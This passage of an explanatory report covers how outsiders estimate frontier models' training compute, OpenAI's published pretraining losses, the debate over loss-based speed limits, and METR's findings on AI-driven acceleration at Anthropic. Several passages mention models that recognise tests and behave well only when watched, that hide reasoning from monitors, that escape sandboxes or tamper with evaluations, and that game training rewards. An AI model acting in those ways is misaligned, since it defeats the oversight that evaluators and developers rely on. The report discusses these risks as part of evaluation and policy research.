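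McCandlish said "most" and named no models, so the statement does not strictly refute the earlier guess. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could be above that. If he is right about Opus 4.x, his original estimate was at least three times too high, even though he based it on prices, hardware and scaling laws. His new estimate might not be much better, because he chose it to fit a ceiling and the true figure could be far lower.

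Anthropic also had a policy reason to publicize the figure. According to 机器之心, it had been calling since June 2026 to lower the American compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP, and low training compute supports that argument. This may explain why Anthropic gave a ceiling and not the numbers for each model, though it doesn't make the statement false.

### Scaling laws from other people's models

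Outsiders can't train a series of small Claude models to find out how Anthropic's models improve with compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) instead uses about 100 publicly available models from different developers, without training any new ones.

Putting all these models on one curve of score against compute works badly, because some developers get much more from the same compute. But models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, so a few underlying abilities can account for most of the differences in scores. The observational method separates two relationships:

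training compute → abilities, which differs between model families

abilities → score on a task, which is the same for all families.

Within a model family, each ability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. If one family reaches a certain level of ability with 10²⁴ FLOP and another needs only 2.5 × 10²³, the second is four times as efficient. Models from either family at that level should get about the same score on a coding test, so researchers can use both families to estimate how ability relates to coding scores.

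Ruan tested this on three kinds of prediction. Several abilities that seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves and were predictable from smaller models. Scores on simpler tests predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. The method also predicted how model improvements would change the benefit of techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and self-consistency, which samples several answers and picks the most common one.

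All these results predate the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and later reasoning models. That training may have changed how scores on simple tests relate to performance on long tasks, so evaluators would need to recheck the relationship on recent models.

The GPT-4 prediction is especially useful to outsiders because it goes directly from some scores to others, without requiring GPT-4's training compute. Estimating compute from scores requires the line for that model's family, and finding that line takes at least two models of known compute. Outsiders may have enough compute figures to draw it for a family of open models, but for Claude they have only a ceiling that applies to most of one year's models.

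### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart. Often no single benchmark allows that comparison, because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and developers don't test every model on every benchmark.

A reference page on the organization, titled *Epoch AI*, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to score exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time. A standard version of the formula is

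expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

An invented example shows how this connects models that took different tests. Set s to 1 for both benchmarks and the easier benchmark's difficulty to 0:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Ability |
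|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Middle | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 3 |

The middle model's 88% on the easier benchmark gives it an ability of 2. It scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark also has a difficulty of 2. The new model's 73% on the harder benchmark gives it an ability of 3, two units above the old model, although the old and new models have no test in common. The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 95% on the easier benchmark.

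The comparison depends on the middle model, so a mistake in its scores would also shift the new model's score. With more models and benchmarks in common, each mistake matters less. Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, only sparse data connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

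A capability index measures what a model can do after all its training, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more compute. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 scores 137 on the AECI and o3 scores 149. Yet Epoch AI lists o3 among the leading models that probably used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

### Effective compute

Researchers often express better methods as if they were extra compute. A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that an older, fixed method would have needed to get the same result:

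effective compute = actual training compute × efficiency gain.

Suppose, as Nesov does in his discussion of Claude, that Anthropic trained Fable 5 with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has since found methods that are three times as efficient. It could then train an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The new model's effective compute would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount needed to match it with the methods used for Fable 5.

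The size of an efficiency gain depends on which older method researchers choose as the baseline and on what they count as the same result. For example, a post-training improvement might multiply effective compute by ten when measured on mathematics problems but leave it unchanged when measured by pretraining loss.

### Better data and better models

"Better methods" covers both the text a model learns from and how the developer builds and trains it. Patel and Han tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset from that year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included changes to the architecture, optimizer and learning rate. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection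 filtered by a program trained to recognize useful text.

Patel and Han then trained models with different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing loss on a fixed text would have been unfair, because some training datasets would have been closer to that text than others. The benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random seeds.

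At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2025 would match one trained with 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2019. That would be a 44-fold gain over six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

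These numbers may be very different for leading models. A compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP has only about 300 million parameters, and GPT-4's training took about two million times as much compute. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters more for small models, which have limited capacity, some of which bad text would use up. A large model may do better with a bigger dataset of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves less text, which the developer would have to repeat many times.

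The 3.7 figure may understate how much better recipes help at large scale. Much research on models aims to make bigger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and within memory limits. These improvements make little difference to a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the experiment mostly misses their value. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and post-training, and used only public recipes and datasets. Their result is good evidence that data improvements can be large, but we can't infer much from it about how much a closed developer has gained from them.

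### More compute or better methods?

An outsider who sees a new model do much better than the last one can estimate, at best, how much effective compute has increased. Suppose it has increased twelvefold. Several explanations would look the same from outside:

| Explanation | Increase in actual compute | Gain from better methods | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger run | 12× | None | 12× |
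| Some of each | 3× | 4× | 12× |
| Better methods alone | None | 12× | 12× |

A company that used 12 times the compute may be unable to repeat that increase soon, because another twelvefold increase would take 144 times the original compute. If it found better methods instead, it can still use them in a larger run, and a competitor that learns them could catch up without buying more chips.

This uncertainty affected early judgments of Anthropic's Mythos model, which did unusually well on agentic tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says Mythos might show that progress is speeding up. But he notes that it is a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Anthropic could easily have distinguished between these explanations because it knew how much compute it had used.

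Even a rough compute figure can help explain why models improved. If GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP took at most 4.5 times as much. Chinchilla's formula implies that a 4.5-fold increase would remove only about a fifth of the loss above the irreducible level, or about a quarter with Besiroglu's corrected constants. Most of the improvement between GPT-4 and these Claude models must therefore have come from better data, better training methods and more effective use of reinforcement learning.

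Kaplan similarly argues, according to 机器之心, that progress in algorithms now accounts for most of the growth in what models can do, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company with few chips could therefore have enough compute for the final run but too little to discover the methods that make such a run worthwhile.

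Even when outsiders know how much compute a developer used, they may not be able to tell how much of a model's improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a developer already uses mixtures of experts, increasing its compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 100,000, increases its effective compute by a factor of about 360,000. An outsider might attribute the extra factor of 3.6 to a new discovery, even though the developer only used an old method in a larger run.

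## What a published loss curve tells outsiders

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He released them anyway because he wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss.

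With the chart, outsiders can follow OpenAI's pretraining separately from everything that comes after it, which they can't do with benchmark scores. But they can't tell from the losses alone how OpenAI lowered them or how much compute it took.

### Pachocki's argument

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. OpenAI's essay describes pretraining as building such a compressor. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out abilities that the compressor already has. If this is right, loss measures how much ability there is to bring out.

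Pachocki supports the argument by matching losses with what the models could do:

| Model | Loss | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model behind OpenAI's mathematics results | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open problems |

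Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more bluntly in a comment collected by thezvi. Thezvi also asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything about the models keeps improving, which can't be determined from thirteen models made by one company.

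Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and more aware that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. He also wants developers to commit to a shared limit that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

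He concedes that loss has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. As models approach the irreducible loss, their loss will fall more slowly, and a small drop will accompany a larger gain in ability.

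### Microsoft on the same test

Microsoft avoided the first of these problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said was in the same range as the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model.

This is the only direct comparison of two closed developers' base models that these disclosures allow. It suggests that Microsoft is not far behind OpenAI in pretraining, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft used more or less compute. The test may also favor OpenAI. OpenAI's training data doesn't contain the exact test text, but if it contains other code by the same engineers, OpenAI's models would be better at predicting code in that style.

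### The bend in early 2026

OpenAI's losses fell much faster in 2026 than before. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight segments to the losses by release date, with a bend in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR now estimates that the speed-up is roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

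The difference matters for Pachocki's proposal. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range he worries about, in a little over five months. At the older rate, it would take more than three years. The newer rate has several possible causes, and whether it will continue depends on which one is responsible.

OpenAI may have caught up after falling behind. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research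 and then used its spare compute for one or more larger runs, which may have overlapped. gw isn't certain this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

A Transformer article from a year earlier supports this account. It attributed the pause in scaling to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, and described both as temporary. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that training a model with a hundred times more compute every two years would require a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold every year, which he thought unrealistic. Doing so every three years might be feasible. On that schedule, one would expect a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop.

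The models may have started to improve their successors. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and partly to automation, but says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The best evidence for a larger role comes from another company, Anthropic. METR studied it with unusually deep access and concluded that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning.

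*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later, AI assistance isn't needed to explain the speed-up. Either way, Anthropic's ECI trend does little to explain why OpenAI's loss curve bent in 2026, because reinforcement learning raises the index without lowering loss.

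The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using little test text. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so chance is unlikely to produce such a large, steady fall in loss. Still, a small sample could contain a lot of one kind of code that the newer models happen to have learned well.

The tokenizer is another possible source of error. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), a model that would have had a loss of 0.86 with the old one has a loss of 0.905. GPT-4o's published loss is 0.904, barely lower than GPT-4's, so the chart could understate progress in 2024. That would make the older trend look too flat and the bend too sharp. The tokenizer change wouldn't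 explain why loss fell so quickly two years later.

OpenAI could also have lowered its losses by training on more code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better even if it is no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han did not use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different datasets.

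Anthropic's curve provides a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That suggests OpenAI's flat stretch is as unusual as its later drop, which best fits delayed research and compute. If AI help had been the main cause of the sharp bend, Anthropic's curve would probably have bent sharply too, unless Anthropic's help arrived more gradually.

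### No bend in the capability indexes

If better base models make better products, a bend in the loss curve should also appear in measures of what the finished models can do. METR found no bend in the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a December 5 research note, which Techkoll describes.

They hypothesize that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. An improvement in either can raise a benchmark score, since both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI. If its earlier progress came mostly from better use of long answers and its 2026 progress came more from better base models, the index could keep rising steadily while loss first stalled and then dropped.

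METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports. But the losses and scores of individual models also suggest it.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and answered Pachocki. He called loss an excellent research tool and agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He objected to loss as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports the figures he used, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the AECI:

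| Model | Loss on the developer's own test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, but their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a more awkward case for Pachocki, because a limit of 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Caputo had similarly objected that compute thresholds miss gains made outside pretraining.

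Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A developer close to a limit on code loss could leave out some of the training text that most resembles the test. The model's measured loss would then stay above the limit while the model kept improving at other things.

Even an honest developer might respond to the limit in ways that defeat its purpose. If it couldn't improve its base models, it would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. The next model might then be a bigger jump than the one the limit had prevented.

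Kaplan offers some evidence that a stronger base model can be safer. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at recognizing tests, and a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested would also score better. The evidence is also weak because it comes from only four models, which differ in other ways besides size.

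Instead of a single threshold on loss, he proposes a combination of measures:

- Benchmarks of models after post-training, such as the ECI.
- Direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.
- Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research.
- Outside auditors who work inside the company.
- A waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

### The case for watching the base model

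Some of Kaplan's criticism applies to a rule that Pachocki didn't propose. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he had already conceded that loss doesn't capture reasoning. His essay would allow developers to add a limit on the ECI.

OpenAI's best argument for using loss as a measure is that it can reflect abilities nobody thinks to test. A benchmark measures only the abilities its designers had in mind, and it stops being useful once models master it. GPT-4 largely mastered the tests researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while loss remained informative for all three models. Loss is also available as soon as pretraining ends, before the developer spends months finding out what reinforcement learning can do with the new base model.

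Keeping models monitorable could be another reason to stop GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 scores lower. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o comes from reasoning that it writes out, which a monitor can read. A stronger base model may be able to do more of this reasoning internally. Kaplan accepts that better pretrained models can reason more without showing it, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked.

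Kaplan responds that developers can strengthen the monitoring model as the monitored model grows. He thinks this would still help catch specific kinds of misbehavior, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation. That may be true of actions that leave traces, but it is less reassuring about plans that a model never writes down.

A loss limit also has an advantage over the training compute thresholds in current laws, because developers can't avoid it by using compute more efficiently. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, pointed out in a comment quoted by thezvi that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

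Loss therefore seems more useful as a warning than as the only limit. A sudden drop would be a good reason for extra testing, but the progress from GPT-4o to o3 showed that a flat curve is a poor reason to be less careful.

### How much compute is behind a fall in loss

Suppose an outsider wants to know how much effective compute took OpenAI from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76. Assume that all its models follow

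L = E + kC^(−b),

where C is effective compute, E is the irreducible loss, and k and b are constants. Write L₁ and C₁ for GPT-4 and L₂ and C₂ for the newer model. Subtracting E from both losses and dividing one by the other removes k:

(L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E) = (C₂/C₁)^b.

Raising both sides to the power 1/b gives the increase in effective compute:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/b).

OpenAI has published neither E nor b, so the outsider has to guess. With E = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the increase is (0.61/0.46)^10, or about 17 times. With E = 0.5 and b = 0.05, it is (0.41/0.26)^20, or about 9,000 times. Both pairs match the two losses exactly. These constants are illustrative, as are the others in this table of results:

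| Irreducible loss, E | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 280× | 17× | 5× |
| 0.5 | 9,000× | 95× | 13× |
| 0.6 | 560,000× | 750× | 39× |

(The last column uses roughly the exponent that Chinchilla's formula implies, though for different text.)

The other losses on the chart don't help, because the compute used for each additional model is also unknown. An outsider can still rule out some values, but the remaining range is very wide. For instance, if Pachocki is right that models will reach 0.68, E must be lower than that. The largest increases in the table would also require implausible improvements in methods.

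The result is only *effective* compute, so it doesn't separate larger runs from better methods. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as outside estimates suggest, a 17-fold increase would be 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 9,000-fold increase would be 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, far beyond any plausible training run, so better methods and data would have had to provide most of that increase.

Forecasts have the same problem. To lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.69, OpenAI needs about five times more effective compute with the first pair of constants and about 530 times more with the second. An outsider who knows only the current loss can't tell whether the next limit is one large training run or several years away.

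The curve tells outsiders more about the change of pace. Under the same formula,

yearly fall in loss = b × (L − E) × yearly growth in ln C.

Comparing two periods cancels b. If a typical loss was 0.9 before the bend and 0.8 after it, METR's two slopes imply that the logarithm of effective compute grew about 8.5 times as fast after the bend with a floor E of 0.3. With E at 0.5, it grew about 9.5 times as fast, so the floor hardly matters here. Both figures assume that the bend is real and that one formula holds for the whole period.

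### What would narrow the range

Even one compute ratio would greatly narrow an outsider's estimates. Suppose OpenAI revealed that GPT-4.5, with its loss of 0.876, took three times as much effective compute as GPT-4 (an invented figure). The outsider could then calculate b for any value of E. If E were 0.3, b would be 0.052, and reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 220 times as much effective compute. If E were 0.5, b would be 0.079, and the same reduction would take about 320 times as much. The ratio would shrink the gap between the two estimates from a factor of more than 500 to less than 1.5.

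The hard part is that OpenAI would have to estimate the effective compute itself, since GPT-4.5 probably used better methods as well as more FLOP. Several other disclosures would be useful:

- **Training FLOP for each model.** This is the horizontal axis that Raschka asked for. It would show how much of the 2026 drop came with larger runs.
- **A series of small models trained with one recipe.** Their losses would give estimates of E and b, even if OpenAI gave compute only relative to its largest model. Its 2023 chart for GPT-4 did this, and a reader could try to take b from that chart, but it describes an older recipe and perhaps different code.
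- **An old recipe and a new one at the same compute.** The gap between their losses would measure the gain from better methods and data, at least at that scale.
- **The loss of an open-weight model on the same code.** OpenAI could test DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, and report bits per byte. Outsiders can estimate that model's training compute, so they would have a known point to compare with OpenAI's.
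- **Losses on text other than code.** If loss on ordinary prose bent just as sharply in 2026, a change in the share of code in the training data would be an unlikely explanation.
- **Details of the measurement.** The size of the test set, the tokenizer for each model and the dates of pretraining would help settle Ord's concern. Release dates can bunch together models that OpenAI had worked on for very different lengths of time.

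Even with all of this, outsiders couldn't calculate the models' sizes without also knowing the number of training tokens.

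## Does missing size and compute limit outside evaluation?

Secrecy about size and compute matters to outside evaluators only if they need those figures. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. Evaluators can't answer some important questions without a model's size, its training compute or the constants of its developer's scaling law.
2. Outside evaluators don't have these figures.
3. Outside estimates are too rough to take their place.
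4. Those questions therefore go unanswered.

The reasoning is valid, but each premise is true for some questions and some evaluators and false for others.

### Which questions need the figures

An evaluator can measure what a model can do today by giving it tasks and grading the results. If the model completes 120 of 200 coding tasks, its success rate on such tasks is about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points, and learning its parameter count wouldn't change that estimate.

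*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least this kind of access, called black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system. The paper also calls the results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, though knowing the parameter count wouldn't solve that problem.

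Other questions are harder to answer by testing alone:

| Question | What an answer takes | Can outsiders answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do today? | Good tests | Yes |
| Did the tests miss some of its ability? | Training compute and a trend to compare with, or permission to fine-tune the model | Sometimes |
| What will the next model do? | Past scores while growth is steady, compute and fitted constants when it isn't | Partly |
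| Did progress come from compute or from better methods? | Compute for successive models and for experiments | Rarely |
| Is the model above a legal threshold? | Total training compute | If it is far from the threshold |
| How soon could others match it? | Training compute and some knowledge of the methods | Very roughly |

Evaluators mostly want a model's parameter count to calculate other quantities, such as training compute or the cost of running the model.

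### When a score looks too low

Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. The prompts may be poor, the model may lack a tool it needs, or it may refuse to answer. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and evaluators can check it by comparing the model's score with a trend.

Take the invented trend used earlier to impute compute, in which models average 60 points at 10²⁴ FLOP and 70 at 10²⁵, and suppose a closed model scores 62. If its training took 10²⁵ FLOP, the score is suspiciously low and the evaluator should try harder. If its training took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 62 is just what the trend predicts. How much the evaluator can conclude depends on how well they know the compute:

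| Estimate of training compute | Score on trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10²⁵ FLOP | 70 | 8 points |
| 10²⁵, within a factor of two | 67 to 73 | 5 to 11 points |
| 10²⁵, within a factor of ten | 60 to 80 | −2 to 18 points |

An estimate within a factor of two is therefore accurate enough here, and outsiders' estimate for GPT-4 was about that accurate, if the leak behind it was correct. For most closed models, outsiders have at best an upper bound, so the premise that their estimates are too rough holds for those models, though not in principle.

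Even knowing the exact compute wouldn't tell an outsider why a model scored low, because the developer's methods may be less efficient than other companies'. The developer can check more precisely by comparing the model with its own smaller models, trained with the same recipe. The fitted constants from the developer's scaling law would help an outsider make this comparison.

Evaluators who can fine-tune the model have a more direct check that needs no compute figure. If a little training on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the first test probably missed some of the model's ability.

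### Forecasting the next model

As long as compute and methods improve at a steady pace, a forecaster can extrapolate past scores by date and ignore compute. One such score is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that both time horizon and compute had grown exponentially since 2019.

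Their paper examines what happens if compute growth slows. They combine a model of how compute and algorithms determine time horizon with a model of how investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. They derive that the growth rate of time horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other.

Suppose the time horizon is 8 hours and doubles every six months (invented numbers). After two years it would reach 128 hours. If the growth rate of compute halves at the start, the doubling time becomes a year and the horizon reaches only 32 hours. A forecaster who didn't know about the slowdown would overestimate the horizon by a factor of four.

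Whitfill and colleagues say their experimental evidence is limited. They also assume that AI could not keep accelerating its own development through better software alone. That assumption looks less safe now than it did in 2025, because METR has since found faster progress at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute.

### Two models with the same score

Consider two closed models that both score 70 on a broad set of tests. Model A took ten times as much training compute as Model B. Assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points for either developer, and that chips cost $2 an hour to rent, as in the earlier estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

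| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 70 | 70 |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost of the training run | $160 million | $16 million |
| Cost of reaching 80 with the same methods | $1.6 billion | $160 million |

A customer choosing between the models may not care about this. But if both developers can afford $160 million for their next run, B's developer can reach 80 with its current methods, while A's developer will stay at 70 unless it finds better ones. A forecaster who sees only the scores would expect both to do equally well.

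The difference also affects how quickly other companies could catch up. Anyone with ordinary methods and $160 million could match either model. A rival with B's methods could do it for $16 million, so a leak from B's developer could allow many more companies to catch up. A government worried about A might reasonably concentrate on access to chips, while one worried about B would also have to consider the security of B's developer.

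Outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart. Estimating compute from benchmark scores would give the same figure for both models, because their scores are equal. A knowledge test might show that A has more parameters, but such tests usually have error ranges so wide that they could easily miss the difference. A leak about the hardware would be enough to distinguish the cases, because one model used ten times as much compute as the other.

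Even with the compute figures, an evaluator would need to know something about B's training methods to make a confident forecast. B's developer might have trained it on the outputs of a stronger model. If so, a larger run could add much less than 10 points without a better teacher model. The developer's methods might also help less at a larger scale, as happened with Microsoft's science-heavy data.

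### What METR learned inside Anthropic

The best evidence of what internal figures add comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. thezvi reports that they also saw training compute figures, scores for unreleased models, records of past gains in algorithmic efficiency and forecasts for a future model.

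METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based partly on Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8).

The unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. thezvi points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR could add three models that finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. For this part of the assessment, METR needed test scores that outsiders didn't have, but it didn't need to know the models' sizes.

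Explaining the acceleration required compute figures. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Outsiders couldn't have ruled out that cause from scores, and some had suspected that Mythos simply came from an unusually large training run.

Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty when it looked for an acceleration in public scores. On three of its four metrics, the best description was that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But within the same few months, developers had started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation for answers. Epoch could date the change but couldn't tell how much each cause had contributed.

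METR's estimate still depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across the alternatives METR tried, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

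METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. He attributes much of the acceleration to the compute that researchers use to test ideas, which is separate from the compute used to train the final models.

He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

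software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If R&D compute stayed on its earlier trend, AI would have to multiply research labor by 3.5 to double the pace of progress. If R&D compute doubled relative to that trend, doubling research labor would be enough. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive, because their extra ideas would be useless without chips to test them.

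This could also explain how progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute. Outsiders can't check it without knowing how much compute Anthropic used for experiments, which a figure for each model's training run wouldn't include. Experiment compute may therefore be the most useful missing number, and even the strictest rules on model size and training compute wouldn't cover it.

### What the redactions changed

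METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but couldn't describe. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

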